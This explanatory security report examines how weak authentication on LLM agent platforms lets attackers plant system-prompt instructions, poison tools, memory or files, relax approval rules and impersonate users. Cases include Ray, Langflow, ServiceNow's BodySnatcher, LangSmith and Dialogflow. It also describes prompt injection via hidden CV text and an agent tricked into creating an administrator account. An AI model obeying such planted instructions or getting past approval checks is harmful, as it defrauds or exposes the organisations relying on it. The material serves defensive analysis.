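# How weak administrative interfaces lead to multi-step compromise of LLM agent platforms

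## What an agent platform's administrative interface controls

A large language model (LLM) takes in text and produces text. An LLM agent is a program that gives such a model a goal and a set of tools, carries out each tool call the model writes and feeds the result back, repeating until the model's output indicates that the job is done. Organisations usually run agents on a platform, which supplies that loop, holds the passwords the tools need and keeps records from one conversation to the next. Administrators set all of this up through the platform's administrative interface, which may be a web page, an API (an interface through which programs send each other requests) or a network socket. This interface is separate from the chat window, which is all that most users see.

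An agent platform's administrative interface is ordinary software with ordinary flaws, such as a missing login check or a page left open to the internet that only the office should reach. These flaws can do more damage than they would on a blog's admin page, because the interface controls a program that reads company mail and runs commands, along with its instructions and credentials. A modest flaw can therefore begin a compromise path, a sequence of steps in which each gives the attacker what the next requires. Researchers have documented many such paths since 2023. In the Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), six cyber security agencies from five countries advise organisations to handle AI security within their existing cyber security frameworks, since AI systems are IT systems and face many of the same threats. This advice applies almost unchanged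 to administrative interfaces.

### A company assistant and one request

A hypothetical wholesaler of kitchen equipment has two hundred staff and an AI assistant. The model belongs to an outside provider, and the wholesaler reaches it over the internet with a provider key, a secret string that identifies the account to bill. Everything else is on one server in the office: the agent runtime (the program that runs the loop), a folder of uploaded files (price lists, contracts, the returns policy), a database of stored memory, and the credentials for the order system and the mail server. The assistant has five tools, which let it search the files, look up an order, issue a refund, send an email and run maintenance commands on the server. Two people in IT manage all this through a web page, the administrative interface.

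The order system connects through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard way to connect agents to tools and data. Anthropic introduced MCP in 2024, according to the Agentic AI Foundation. Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026) reports more than 400 million monthly downloads of MCP's development kits. The July 2026 release tightened the protocol's authorisation rules, which cover the connection between an agent and a tool server. But the platform determines who may add a tool server to the wholesaler's list.

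A sales clerk types that a customer's mixer arrived broken, gives the order number and asks for a refund. The chat page checks the clerk's login and passes the message to the runtime. The runtime assembles a prompt from the system prompt (the operator's standing instructions), descriptions of the five tools, any notes in memory about this customer, a passage from the returns policy and the clerk's message. It sends this prompt to the provider, and the model returns a short piece of text that names the order-lookup tool and the order number. The model cannot access the order system directly, so the runtime makes the call with the stored credential and appends the result to the prompt.

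On the second pass, the model generates a request for a €340 refund. The approval rules require a supervisor's consent for refunds above €200, so the runtime pauses until the supervisor approves. The refund then goes through, the clerk receives a polite confirmation, and the runtime saves a note that this customer has now had two breakages.

*Containing the Autonomous Operator* (2026) identifies three properties of this loop that matter for security. Tool results re-enter the prompt and can influence the next choice. The model selects tools and arguments at run time, so the sequence isn't fixed in advance. Memory carries over, so a single bad entry can persist. *MemLineage* (2026) gives a slightly more formal model: a memory store $M$; a retrieval step that uses a query $q$ to pick a subset $R(q) \subseteq M$ for the next prompt; a set of tools $T$; and a sensitive subset $T_{\text{sens}}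 \subseteq T$, whose unauthorised use the defender wants to prevent. At the wholesaler, refunds, email and server commands belong in $T_{\text{sens}}$. These are its privileged tools, which let the agent take consequential actions. An administrator can rewrite $M$, extend $T$ and decide which tools count as sensitive without sending the model a message.

### What an administrator can change or read

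The system prompt is the most obvious target. *Toward a Safe Internet of Agents* (Wibowo and Polyzos, 2026) describes it as the place where developers define an agent's role, boundaries and constraints. If an administrator edits one sentence, every later conversation starts from the new version, but the chat page looks the same. According to *Modify AI Agent Configuration*, an entry in MITRE D3FEND, a public catalogue of attacks on AI systems, such changes persist beyond any single agent and affect every agent that shares the configuration. An attacker who only reads the prompt can also do damage, because some operators put passwords or confidential procedures in it. For this reason, *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (Hashemi Natanzi and Tang, 2026) recommends that developers treat prompts as configuration that outsiders may recover.

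The tool list limits what the agent can do. Adding an entry gives the agent a new capability. An altered entry is harder to spot, because the agent still calls a tool with a familiar name while the tool sends its output elsewhere or performs extra actions; MITRE D3FEND's *AI Agent Tool Poisoning* covers both variants. The wording of an entry also matters, because models choose tools by their descriptions and, as the Australian Signals Directorate and its partners note, choose persuasively described ones more often. In the agent systems that *MalTool* (2026) examines, a malicious tool also inherits the agent's other privileges, including access to files, memory and user credentials.

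Approval rules determine which calls must wait for a human. These rules are often kept on a separate server, as in *AgentGuard* (2026), a research system for controlling tool use. Developers add about ten lines of code to an existing agent, and the server then inspects the agent's activity by applying fixed rules, consulting a second LLM, or asking a person. Users set the policy in forms on the server's web front end. This design is sensible, but the approvals are only as secure as the login on that front end. The six agencies recommend that designers or operators, never the agent, decide when a human must approve an action. An intruder with operator rights can therefore relax the approval requirements.

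Changes to stored memory take effect more slowly. Suppose someone with administrator access adds a false note that a certain customer has standing approval for refunds. The note will sit among thousands of genuine ones until the customer's name comes up, when the runtime will paste it into the prompt as background. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) recommends treating every write to memory as a security decision, recording who wrote each entry and where it came from, and keeping facts separate from rules so that untrusted content cannot create an authorisation. These measures do not address entries written through a compromised administrator account, because the recorded author is a real administrator. Anyone who can read the memory store can also see what staff have been telling the assistant.

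Uploaded files resemble memory, except that people expect them to be authoritative. MITRE D3FEND's *AI Agent Tool Data Poisoning* describes documents that attackers plant where an agent's tools will find them, written so that common queries retrieve them. The planted text may contain instructions for the model, but false data, such as a wrong bank account number in a price list, is enough for an attack.

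Unlike with everything above, an attacker only needs to read provider keys and other credentials to be able to misuse them. Anyone with a copied provider key can run up charges on the wholesaler's account from anywhere. Anyone with the order-system password can issue refunds directly, bypassing the agent and any approval rules. Zenity, a security company that worked on the same catalogue, lists stealing credentials from an agent's configuration as a separate technique. A server that holds keys to many systems is an attractive target, as the six agencies also observe, but much less so if the platform never displays a key after someone has entered it.

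*Agentao* (2026) adds audit logs to the assets that an agent runtime must protect. At the wholesaler, the logs hold the full text of prompts and tool calls, so they contain confidential data and are also the main evidence for investigating an intrusion.

### Two checks and four ways they fail

Two checks control access to these settings. Authentication checks who is making a request. The *Glossary* from NIST, the US standards institute, defines it as the process by which a claimant proves control of an authenticator, such as a password or a cryptographic module, that belongs to a particular account. Authorisation checks whether that identity is allowed to take the requested action, and software usually decides this from account attributes such as group membership.

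Authentication can fail while authorisation works, and the reverse. Suppose the wholesaler's server correctly allows only the IT group to edit the system prompt, but takes the requester's name from a field that the requester fills in. A stranger who enters the IT manager's name can then edit the prompt, because authentication has failed even though the authorisation rule is sound. In the six agencies' example of failed authorisation, an insider asks an update agent with broad write access to a company's machines to install a patch and clean up the firewall logs, and the agent does both. The system may have identified the insider correctly, but the agent's own permissions allow the deletion, and nothing checks whether the insider, who is outside the privileged IT group, was entitled to request it.

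From the outside, several quite different faults look like "the attacker got into the admin page", and they need different repairs.

A missing authentication check means that the developer wrote a function without code to verify who is calling it. Long passwords don't help, because the server never requires one. To fix the flaw, the developer has to add the check and the operator has to install the new version.

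A platform with a default credential has a working login check, but it accepts a username and password that the vendor shipped with every copy, so anyone can find them out. The operator can fix this in a minute, without the vendor's help, by changing the password. The vendor can prevent the problem by not letting the platform start until the password has been changed.

After a user logs in, the server gives the browser a session secret that links later requests to that login, so the user does not have to enter a password each time. An attacker who obtains a copy of this secret can impersonate the user, and changing the password may not help until the server also cancels the old session. Cross-site request forgery is a related attack in which the attacker never sees the secret. When a logged-in administrator visits a hostile website, the site makes the administrator's browser send the attacker's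 request to the server.

The last fault, a check at the wrong layer, is the easiest for developers to overlook, because a check does exist. For example, the web page may hide the "edit" button from ordinary users while the API behind it accepts edits from anyone. Or the platform may trust every request that arrives over loopback, the network address by which a computer reaches only itself, although a web page open in a browser on that computer may be able to send requests there too. A system-prompt rule that only managers may order refunds has the same fault, because the model can fail to follow it. *Agentao* is designed on the premise that natural-language instructions are not a reliable security boundary. The agencies describe a similar mistake in timing, in which a platform evaluates permissions only once, at start-up, and keeps honouring an "allow" long after it should have been revoked.

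### Five stages, from the network to an effect

A compromise path through an administrative interface has up to five stages.

1. Reaching the interface: the attacker can get a request to it, whether over the internet, from inside the office network or by way of somebody else's browser.
2. Obtaining an identity: the platform accepts the attacker as some account, however humble.
3. Gaining authority: that account can do things that the operator meant to reserve for administrators.
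4. Changing or reading state: the attacker edits or copies instructions, tools, rules, memory, files or keys.
5. Producing an effect: the agent acts on the altered state, or the attacker acts on the host (the machine that runs the platform) or on an outside service with a copied key.

In the first stage of a possible attack on the wholesaler, the attacker finds the administrative page, which the IT manager opened to the internet last winter so that a contractor could work from home and then forgot to close. The platform lets anyone who finds the page register an ordinary account, a convenience for new staff, so the attacker registers one. An ordinary account can only chat, but the function that saves a user's profile also saves the user's role, and the server does not check whether the user is allowed to change it. The attacker uses this function to become an administrator. The attacker can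 then quickly complete the fourth stage by copying the stored conversations and adding a sentence to the system prompt that tells the assistant to send a copy of every large quotation to an outside mailbox for archiving.

Nothing more happens until Monday, when a salesperson asks the assistant to email a quotation and it sends two emails. The mail log attributes both to the assistant, as it does hundreds of others each week. Similar attribution delays detection in the agencies' hypothetical case of a procurement agent with too many privileges, where the system records the attacker's actions under a trusted agent's name and the logs look legitimate. If the attacker had used the maintenance tool instead, the attack would have affected the server, with whatever permissions the runtime has there.

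Blocking any one of the five steps would have stopped this attack. But repairing the role flaw on Tuesday doesn't remove the extra sentence from the system prompt, so the copies keep going out. Other attacks can take fewer steps. A default administrator password or a stolen administrator session gives the attacker both identity and authority at once. If a check is missing, the attacker may not need an identity.

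Public records of flaws cover only parts of such paths. A CVE (Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures) number publicly identifies one software flaw, and the CVSS (Common Vulnerability Scoring System) rates its severity from 0 to 10. The role flaw would get a CVE number, but its score would be somewhat lower because the attacker needs an account first, even though anybody could have one at the wholesaler. The page left open to the internet would normally get no number because it is the company's own mistake. A security team that fixes flaws in order of score could reasonably leave the role flaw until next month.

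### How this differs from prompt injection

Much of the discussion of agent security concerns a different route, prompt injection, in which an attacker gets a model, or the application around it, to treat text the attacker controls as instructions. The attacker may type the text into the chat or, in the indirect form, leave it in an email, web page or document that the agent will later read. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a post for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, David C describes a recruiter who uses a model to score CVs, one of which contains hidden text instructing the model to approve the candidate. Databases once had a similar weakness, which developers largely fixed by passing data to the database separately from commands. Language models have no such separation because they only predict the next token (a fragment of text) from the text so far.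 David C therefore calls them "inherently confusable" deputies, meaning privileged programs that someone without privileges can trick into misusing those privileges, and doubts that anyone will ever fully fix the problem.

An attacker who gets in through the administrative interface doesn't need to persuade the model. The wholesaler's model faithfully followed its instructions, one of which the intruder had written. Better training doesn't fix this and may make it slightly worse. Developers train models to rank the operator's instructions above anything they read in a document, which protects the recruiter from instructions hidden in a CV but also keeps the model from overruling the intruder's instruction. However, a server that doesn't authenticate callers has a familiar kind of bug, which a developer can fix permanently.

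*SoK* (Yang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) reviews 197 works on multi-agent systems and distinguishes attackers who control outside content, or who have an ordinary user's access, from those who control infrastructure such as the coordinator or the state store. Hashemi Natanzi and Tang describe a similar category, the "insider or operator", who has access to prompts, logs and deployment settings, and they recommend separation of duties and approval workflows as defenses. An outsider can gain the same access through a multi-step compromise.

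It is hard to say whether prompt injection or a weak administrative interface does more harm. OWASP, a non-profit that ranks software risks, put prompt injection first in its 2026 list for LLM applications, based on practitioners' judgement. Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* reports that it would have missed the top ten on recorded incidents alone. OWASP's explanation is that teams work hard to stop injection, so fewer clear-cut cases reach a public database. That is plausible, and comparisons need care because a flaw in an administrative interface usually gets a CVE number, while a successful injection often leaves no public trace.

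The two routes can also be combined. An attacker can use the administrative interface to plant hostile text in a memory or file, and an injected instruction can change the platform's settings if the agent has a tool for doing so. The standard advice on injection is now to assume that it will sometimes succeed and to limit what the model can do. In announcing the list, OWASP (2026) quoted its founder, Steve Wilson, on "putting enforceable controls around what these systems can access, decide and do". At the wholesaler, those controls are the tool list and the approval rules. Both are set through the administrative interface, so an attacker who gets past a weak check there can also remove the main defence against prompt injection.

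## Interfaces that assumed a trusted network: from Ray in 2023 to Langflow in 2026

Agent platforms inherited much of their design from software for training and running machine-learning models. Engineers usually kept that software on a private network and assumed that anyone who could reach a server was a colleague, so many of its administrative interfaces had no login. *InferD* (Hammouchi and Lenzini, 2026), a paper on decoy servers that record attacks on AI infrastructure, describes a recurring pattern in which developers assume a trusted network and leave the operator to provide it. One example is Ollama, a program for running language models on one's own hardware. By default it accepts connections only from the machine it runs on, but its documented multi-user setup opens it to the whole network. Hammouchi and Lenzini argue that when operators don't add the missing isolation, exposure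 is a predictable result of this pattern and not simply carelessness.

### Ray and the firewall it relied on

Their other example, Ray, has the longest public record. Ray is an open-source framework that runs Python programs across a cluster of machines. Companies use it to train and serve large models. It isn't an agent platform, but its dashboard is the same kind of administrative interface. Engineers submit programs through the dashboard's Jobs API, and Ray runs them.

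Ray's *Security* page warns that anyone who can reach these services can run any code on the cluster. Ray "faithfully executes code that is passed to it", whether that code is a tuning experiment or a rootkit (software that hides an intruder's presence). The page assigns responsibility for the surrounding network to whoever supplies the machines, and responsibility for the code to the developers who run it. Ray also doesn't isolate developers who share a cluster from one another, so teams that need isolation must use separate clusters.

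In late 2023 the security companies Bishop Fox and Protect AI and the researcher Sierra Haex reported five flaws in Ray. Anyscale, the company that maintains Ray, fixed four. It declined to call the fifth, the missing login (CVE-2023-48022), a vulnerability or even a bug. Anyscale's *Update on Ray CVEs* (2023) places the security boundary outside the cluster. It explains that one of the repaired bugs had let a malformed web address run code through the dashboard, but gave an attacker no extra privilege, because anyone able to send that request could also run the same code through the dashboard's normal functions. Anyscale had considered adding authentication but held back because it feared users would trust it too much and neglect their networks. It now promised to add a login in a future release, as a second layer.

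The argument about privilege is correct if the boundary exists, but Ray could not ensure that it did. Oligo Security found that Ray's official guide for Kubernetes, a system for running software across many servers, encouraged operators to let the dashboard listen on every network interface, and that ready-made templates did the same. Industry experts whom Oligo consulted had never heard of the Jobs API. An operator could follow the instructions without learning that only a firewall kept strangers out.

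### The attacks on exposed clusters

Oligo published evidence on 26 March 2024 that attackers had compromised hundreds of such clusters, according to R Street Institute's *Lessons Learned from the “ShadowRay” Campaign*. Most were already running cryptocurrency miners or reverse shells, which are connections that let an intruder type commands on the machine. The oldest reverse shell dated from 5 September 2023, before the flaw had a public record. MITRE ATT&CK's *ShadowRay*, an entry in a public catalogue of attackers' methods, gives the same starting month, but it takes its dates from a single outside report, so it adds no independent confirmation.

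An attacker who reached the dashboard could run a program without logging in or gaining extra privileges, and that program could read whatever the cluster could read. On the compromised machines, Oligo found passwords to production databases, private keys for logging in to other servers, and tokens for OpenAI, Slack and the payment company Stripe. Some tokens for Hugging Face, a site where developers share models, allowed their holder to overwrite existing models, which could have exposed anyone who later downloaded them to an attack. Many clusters ran with full administrator privileges on their machines.

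In the dashboard's history of submitted jobs, Oligo's researchers saw attackers copying files of password hashes (scrambled passwords that an attacker can try to recover). For most of the other credentials, they showed only that an intruder could have taken them. Their widely repeated figure of almost a billion dollars is an estimate of the value of the machines and computing power that attackers might have controlled, not of anyone's losses.

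The dispute over the fifth flaw also made the flaw harder to notice. NVD's *CVE-2023-48022 Detail*, the entry in the US government's vulnerability database, is labeled "Disputed" and includes Anyscale's position beside the description. The CVE Program takes no side in such disputes. Oligo reported that many scanning tools skip disputed entries, and Google's database of open-source flaws had no entry for this one. A security team could therefore scan its systems and miss a flaw with a severity score of 9.8.

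Anyscale responded to the attacks with a tool that tests from outside whether a cluster's ports respond. The company explained that the tool can miss an exposed cluster, because a firewall may forward traffic from a port that the tool didn't try, and that it warns about any port that responds, though the service there may well require a password.

*ShadowRay 2.0* (Lumelsky and Elbaz, 2025), also written for Oligo, reported a campaign by different attackers, discovered in early November 2025 and possibly active since September 2024. The attackers used Ray's own scheduler to send their program to every machine in a cluster, so they needed no further flaw to spread. They also read the error messages in the job history, corrected their code and tried again. The researchers thought a language model had probably written much of that code. On 5 November, GitLab removed the account that distributed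 it, but a replacement was running on GitHub within days.

Lumelsky and Elbaz counted more than 230,000 Ray servers reachable from the internet, up from a few thousand at the time of the first report. Some were decoys, and the researchers confirmed only a portion as vulnerable or compromised. Still, the count suggests that two years of warnings in the documentation had not kept Ray behind firewalls.

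### A web page inside the trusted network

CVE-2025-62593 left Ray open to attack even on a developer's laptop with nothing exposed to the internet. A script from any site the developer visited would run in a browser on the same laptop, and could reach Ray from there.

Ray tried to block requests from browsers by checking the User-Agent header, which identifies the software making a request, and rejecting any that began the way browsers' headers do. Saglam (2026), writing for Anyscale in *CVE-2025-62593 and the CISA KEV listing*, explains that web standards allow a page's script to change that header, and that Firefox and Safari follow the standard but Chrome does not. Browsers also enforce the same-origin policy, which stops a page on one site from reading another site's replies. The researchers who found the flaw got around this policy with DNS rebinding, which makes a browser treat the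 attacker's domain name and a service on the local machine as one site. An attacker could then run commands on a developer's laptop if the developer opened a malicious page or was shown a malicious advertisement.

Ray 2.52.0, released on 26 November 2025, replaced the check with proper controls on which sites may send requests. Two days later, the assessment in the flaw's official record, MITRE's *CVE-2025-62593*, listed only a proof of concept. On 17 August 2026 the US agency CISA added the flaw to its Known Exploited Vulnerabilities (KEV) catalogue, a list of flaws that attackers have used, and gave federal civilian agencies three days to deal with it.

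Saglam now advises operators to draw the network boundary as tightly as they can, because the original design in effect authorises every host and service inside it to submit work. A firewall filters traffic by network location, so it does not block the malicious script, which runs in a permitted place.

### Ray gets a login

The same release added the login that Anyscale had promised two years earlier. Ray can now require a token, a long secret string, with every request. A script on a hostile page cannot read or guess the token, so even a successful rebinding attack fails at authentication. Anyscale said the feature made "secure-by-default the new norm".

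Ray 2.52.0 left token authentication off by default. VulnCheck's *Anyscale Ray v2.52.0 Token Authentication Disabled by Default Insecure Configuration*, an advisory crediting the researcher Jonathan Leitschuh, treated this as a new flaw with a severity of 9.3. The CVE Program then withdrew the flaw's CVE number. According to OpenCVE's *CVE-2025-34351* (2025), the program decided that the report did not identify a valid vulnerability under the vendor's security model and that it conflicted with the disputed entry from 2023. A developer's stated assumptions can therefore determine whether a missing check counts as a flaw, and the same problem arises with the unsafe defaults of model gateways.

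Ray has since changed the default in steps. Ray 2.59, released on 2 October 2026, turns on token authentication by default for clusters that a program starts on its own machine. According to Ray's documentation, an engineer who starts a cluster by hand without first creating a token still gets a cluster with no login, along with a warning. From version 2.61 the rule covers every cluster, and the documentation for that version says the main machine of a hand-started cluster will not start without a token unless the operator has explicitly opted out. This is much better than written advice, because operators who have never read the security page will still encounter the requirement.

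Older versions of Ray will stay in use for some time. The most popular release over the latest quarter, 2.56.1, made up only 14% of downloads, according to pepy.tech's statistics page for the package, *ray*. Those figures include automated test systems, so they are a rough guide to what companies run.

The token also does less than a full login system. Everyone on a cluster shares it, it never expires, and it crosses the network in plaintext unless the operator adds encryption. Ray can authenticate a request by checking that the sender has the token, but it still has no authorisation controls to let one developer submit jobs and stop another from doing so.

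### When editing a workflow means running code

Ray's users know that they are sending it programs, but this is much less obvious in visual agent builders. In Langflow, an open-source builder, users assemble an agent on a web page by connecting boxes. One box might call a model, and the next might search a folder of documents. Each box runs Python on the server. Users can also write their own boxes, so testing a workflow can run user-written Python there too.

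If the kitchen-equipment wholesaler rebuilt its assistant in a tool like this, it might let someone in marketing edit the workflow to make the replies friendlier. That person could add a box containing a few lines of code. Unless the platform isolates the code, it runs with the runtime's permissions on the server that stores the order-system password and the provider key. Permission to edit the workflow is then equivalent to command-line access to that server, which the company would never have given marketing. The "editor" role also offers administrators little protection, because an editor's code may be able to read the secrets on which their accounts depend.

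A builder therefore has to guard every function that accepts all or part of a workflow as strictly as it would guard a command line. That includes functions that sound harmless, such as previewing a workflow or checking it for mistakes. Langflow has had four serious flaws since 2025 in which this protection failed.

### Langflow's four flaws

The first, CVE-2025-3248, was in a function that checked whether a component's code was valid. According to *H3-2025-0025*, an advisory from the security company Horizon3.ai, the function executed the Python code it received. It also had no authentication check, so anyone who could reach the server could take it over without an account and access the data sources connected to it. GCVE (2025), a public vulnerability database, credits the discovery to Naveen Sunkavally of Horizon3.ai, dates the record to 7 April 2025 and lists exploitation as active. CISA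 added the flaw to the KEV catalogue.

Langflow 1.3.0 correctly fixed the missing authentication check by requiring a login for the function. Anyone with an account could still run code on the server, as the product intends, so the login was now the only thing preventing an outsider from doing the same.

CVE-2025-34291, made public in December 2025, let an attacker bypass Langflow's login through a user's browser. Langflow's server allowed any website to send it requests with the user's cookies attached and read the replies. One of those cookies could renew a session, and browsers would send it even with requests from other sites. If a logged-in user visited a hostile page, the page could request new session tokens from Langflow and keep them. This goes further than ordinary cross-site request forgery because the attacker obtains the session secret. With the tokens, the attacker could act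 as that user and take over the server through Langflow's built-in code execution. Much as with Ray on the laptop, Langflow did not check where requests came from. The fix for this kind of flaw is to restrict which sites can make such requests and to prevent browsers from sending the session cookie with requests from any other site.

CVE-2026-33017 (March 2026) affected a Langflow feature that lets operators publish a workflow, such as a website chatbot, for visitors to use without an account. The function that ran these public workflows also let the visitor supply a complete replacement for the stored workflow, and the server would run any code the replacement contained. Attackers soon exploited this. Requiring a login would have broken the feature, but the server lacked an authorisation check that would let visitors run a workflow without letting them redefine it. Version 1.9.0 fixed the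 flaw by making the server run only the operator's saved copy.

CVE-2026-9198 concerns Langflow's automatic login mode, which signs visitors in without a password. The mode is meant as a convenience for people trying the program on their own computers, and it relies on the old assumption that whoever can reach the page must be its owner. On a server that other people can reach, a stranger can get a session this way, and a session is enough to run code. Operators should require a real login before they let anyone else connect.

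### Why it kept happening

Langflow's four flaws came to light partly because the product is popular and, after the first became a known target, researchers and attackers had good reason to look for more. Its competitors aren't necessarily safer, since fewer people may have looked for flaws in some of them.

But the flaws also share a cause in Langflow's purpose, which is to run users' code. Anyone who reaches that function can run code on the server, and attackers could reach it through the code checker, a logged-in user's session, the public chatbot or the automatic login. The developers had to secure each route with a different check. The fix in version 1.3.0 secured the code checker but not a public function elsewhere in the program that could also execute code. Ray for years relied almost entirely on the surrounding network for security, and its internal check against requests from browsers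 also failed.

If the server had checked, just before running code, that an authorised account had submitted or saved it, a stranger could not have run code through two of the four routes, the open code checker and the replaceable public workflow. This check does not stop an attacker with a stolen or automatically granted session, because the request then comes from an account that is allowed to run code. The damage in those cases depends on what the running code can reach, and it is much smaller if user-written components run in a separate, restricted process with no access to the provider keys.

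## Acting as someone else on hosted agent platforms, October 2025 to July 2026

On a hosted agent platform, the vendor runs the servers, installs the fixes and handles the logins, so a customer can't leave the whole platform open to the internet as Ray's operators did. But the vendor has to keep many people's data and permissions separate. Agents on these platforms often work under a delegated identity, meaning they act in a user's name and with that user's permissions. The platform therefore has to pass the correct user's identity from the chat through to the tool.

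Suppose the kitchen-equipment wholesaler moves its assistant to such a platform and lets staff use it from Slack, a workplace messaging service. When the sales clerk asks for a refund, the platform has to match the Slack user to a staff account, record the clerk's name with the job, put the job in a queue, start an agent and fetch the credential that lets a tool act for the clerk. If somebody swaps the name at one of these steps and no later component checks it, the agent will act with the wrong person's permissions. The order system won't detect the swap, because it receives a valid credential.

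### ServiceNow's shared secret

Large organisations use ServiceNow for help desks and other internal services. Its older chatbot, Virtual Agent, matches each message to a "topic", a fixed workflow such as resetting a password or filing a ticket. The Virtual Agent API lets employees use the chatbot from Slack or Microsoft Teams without logging in to ServiceNow. A newer application, Now Assist AI Agents, adds agents that run on language models. Aaron Costello found a way to reach these agents through the Virtual Agent API. He leads security research at AppOmni, which sells protection for hosted business software. AppOmni named the flaw BodySnatcher (CVE-2025-12420).

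A message from outside has to pass two checks. The API uses a secret to authenticate the integration, such as the company's Slack connection, and then links the sender to a ServiceNow account. Now Assist AI Agents came with new integrations for outside AI agents, and both checks were weak in them. ServiceNow shipped these integrations with the same secret to every customer, so anyone who learned it could pass the first check at any customer that had them active. Account linking required only an email address. If the address belonged to a real user, the platform treated the rest of the conversation as that user's.

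This route bypassed the normal login, so neither multi-factor authentication nor single sign-on helped. Multi-factor authentication requires a second proof of identity, such as a code from a phone, and single sign-on lets people use one login for several applications.

Even so, Costello rates the risk from these two weaknesses alone as relatively minimal. An attacker posing as an administrator could only start topics, and a topic does only what its developer laid out. The attacker's most useful option was to have the chatbot pass a message to a human on the support desk, who would see a request from a trusted colleague. But the integration sent replies to a preset address that the attacker didn't control, so the attacker couldn't answer questions about the request.

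### The agent that could create any record

ServiceNow's separate interface for outside agents requires a ServiceNow account, but it converts each request into a Virtual Agent message and puts it in Virtual Agent's queue. Costello worked out that a message sent through the less protected API could start the same internal topic, which then starts an agent. Any active agent would run, deployed or not, if the user had the necessary permissions. People who knew the platform had generally believed that, outside testing, an agent would run only in a channel where an administrator had enabled Now Assist. Costello had to infer parts of the internal sequence because ServiceNow hides some of the code, but the demonstration worked.

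The attacker still needed an agent with useful capabilities. ServiceNow included example agents with the application, and one of them, for managing records, had a tool that could create a record in any table. ServiceNow also stores user accounts and role assignments in tables, so this agent could create an administrator. An attacker did not have to look for the agent because it had the same identifier at every customer.

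In the demonstration, Costello impersonated an administrator and asked the agent to create an account and give it the administrator role. The second step required the new account's identifier, which Costello could not see because the replies went elsewhere. Costello therefore put both steps in one request, and the agent used the identifier from the first step to complete the second. A routine password reset then gave Costello a working administrator login.

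The tool asked for confirmation before each change, but the platform accepted the answer from the same impersonated conversation, so the approval step depended on the identity check that had already failed. This kind of approval protects users against an agent's mistakes, but it protects them against impersonators only if the platform asks the real user through a channel that requires a proper login.

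Costello reported the flaw on 23 October 2025. ServiceNow fixed it on 30 October and emailed customers the same day. The public record, MITRE's *CVE-2025-12420* (2026), appeared on 12 January with a severity score of 9.3. Two days later, Willing (2026) reported AppOmni's account in *AppOmni Uncovers Agentic AI Security Vulnerability in ServiceNow’s API and Agents*. Security Boulevard's *AppOmni Surfaces BodySnatcher AI Agent Security Flaw Affecting ServiceNow Apps* (2026) reports no known exploitation, as does CISA's assessment in the public record. ServiceNow updated the instances it hosts, but customers who run the software themselves need at least version 5.1.18 or 5.2.19 of Now Assist AI Agents, and 3.15.2 or 4.0.4 of the Virtual Agent API.

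ServiceNow initially responded by replacing the secret and removing the record-management agent. AppOmni calls these point-in-time fixes, because a customer can build an equally powerful agent or configure another integration just as loosely. Requiring a second factor during account linking would have stopped the attack at the impersonation stage. AppOmni also recommends reviewing agents before deployment and switching off unused ones.

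The agent acted under the impersonated administrator's identity, which the platform could have verified at no fewer than two later points. Before starting an agent, it could have checked how the user had logged in, since an email address may be enough for filing a ticket but not for running a privileged tool. Before writing to the table of roles, it could have required a fresh login. MITRE's record classifies the flaw as "Execution with Unnecessary Privileges", which fits the agent's actions better than the impersonation. But the record's description mentions only the impersonation, so a security team reading it would not learn that a built-in agent had made the flaw much worse.

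### LangSmith: the right name, then the wrong one

Unlike ServiceNow's integrations, LangSmith Agent Builder established who was writing, but it then let the user change that identity. Agent Builder, a LangChain service since renamed LangSmith Fleet, lets people create agents without writing code and connect them to services such as Gmail, Slack and GitHub. A single server application hosts all users' agents and is responsible for keeping them apart.

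When a user starts an agent, the server authenticates the user and saves a record of the job, including the user's identity, in a database. A separate program, the worker, picks up the job and acts on behalf of the user identified in the record. *Executing AI agent on behalf another user in LangSmith Agent Builder (Resolved)*, by the pseudonymous researcher 0xn3va, shows how an attacker could put another user's identity in that record.

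The server always overwrote the identity field with the authenticated user's details, but it also saved extra fields it didn't need. Just before saving, it removed a character that the database can't store, which could turn a harmless extra field into a second copy of the identity field. The database kept the later copy, which was the attacker's. Each step looks reasonable in isolation, but the server should have checked the data again after altering it.

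The false name wasn't enough to use the victim's Slack account, because the tools also required a signed key. But the agent renewed keys that were about to expire, and it read the expiry date without verifying the signature. A made-up key that appeared to have expired would therefore make the platform issue a genuine one for whichever user the job record named.

At this point the attack failed. The worker now treated the victim as the user running the agent. The victim had no access to the attacker's agent, so the authorisation check stopped the worker from loading any tools. 0xn3va got past the check by making the victim the agent's owner. The platform let only owners edit an agent, but it didn't stop them from changing the field that recorded the owner. After that change, the check passed, and the agent read messages from the Slack channel of 0xn3va's test victim.

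An attacker needed the victim's internal user and organisation identifiers, which are usually harder to find than an email address. The victim did not have to click on anything. 0xn3va reported the chain on 6 February 2026. LangChain fixed it within hours and found no evidence that anyone had exploited it.

The agent acted as the victim. The worker could have prevented this by confirming that the identity in the job record was the one the server had authenticated, for example by verifying a signature over that field. Verifying the old key's signature before issuing a new one would also have stopped the attack. 0xn3va adds that the damage was greater because the platform tied connections to outside services to the user's account instead of to particular agents. If a victim had connected Gmail so that one agent could summarise the morning's mail, the attacker's agent could use that connection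 too.

### Google: one editor, every agent in the project

Dialogflow CX is Google's service for building customer-service chatbots and voice assistants. Developers can add Code Blocks, short pieces of Python that run during a conversation, so permission to edit an agent includes permission to run code, as with Langflow. Google runs that code on its own servers, so the danger to the customer's machines is smaller, but Varonis' *Rogue Agent* (2026) describes a danger to the customer's other agents.

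All the agents with Code Blocks in one Google Cloud project (the unit in which customers group their resources) shared a single execution environment, which contained the file that ran their Code Blocks. Code in any block could overwrite this file, so a developer with permission to edit one agent could replace it for all of them. The replacement then ran whenever a user wrote to any of these agents. It could copy the conversation and send replies that seemed to come from the agent, such as a request to re-enter a password.

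Afterwards the attacker could restore the original Code Block, and the customer's console would look normal. The altered file sat in a Google-managed environment that customers couldn't inspect, and Google's logging service did not record the change. Varonis now advises customers to review old records of who edited which agent, though a malicious edit may look ordinary.

Far fewer people could have exploited this flaw than ServiceNow's. As The Hacker News (2026) points out, the attacker already needed edit rights on one of these agents, so the realistic culprit is a malicious insider or someone who has taken over a developer's account. Varonis reported the flaw in November 2025. Google released a first fix in April 2026 and a complete one in June, seven months after the report. In Axios' *Google patched AI chatbot flaw that could have exposed customer conversations* (2026), a Google Cloud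 spokesperson said the company knew of no sign that customers had been compromised. The missing log entries make that assurance somewhat weaker, at least for customers trying to check for themselves.

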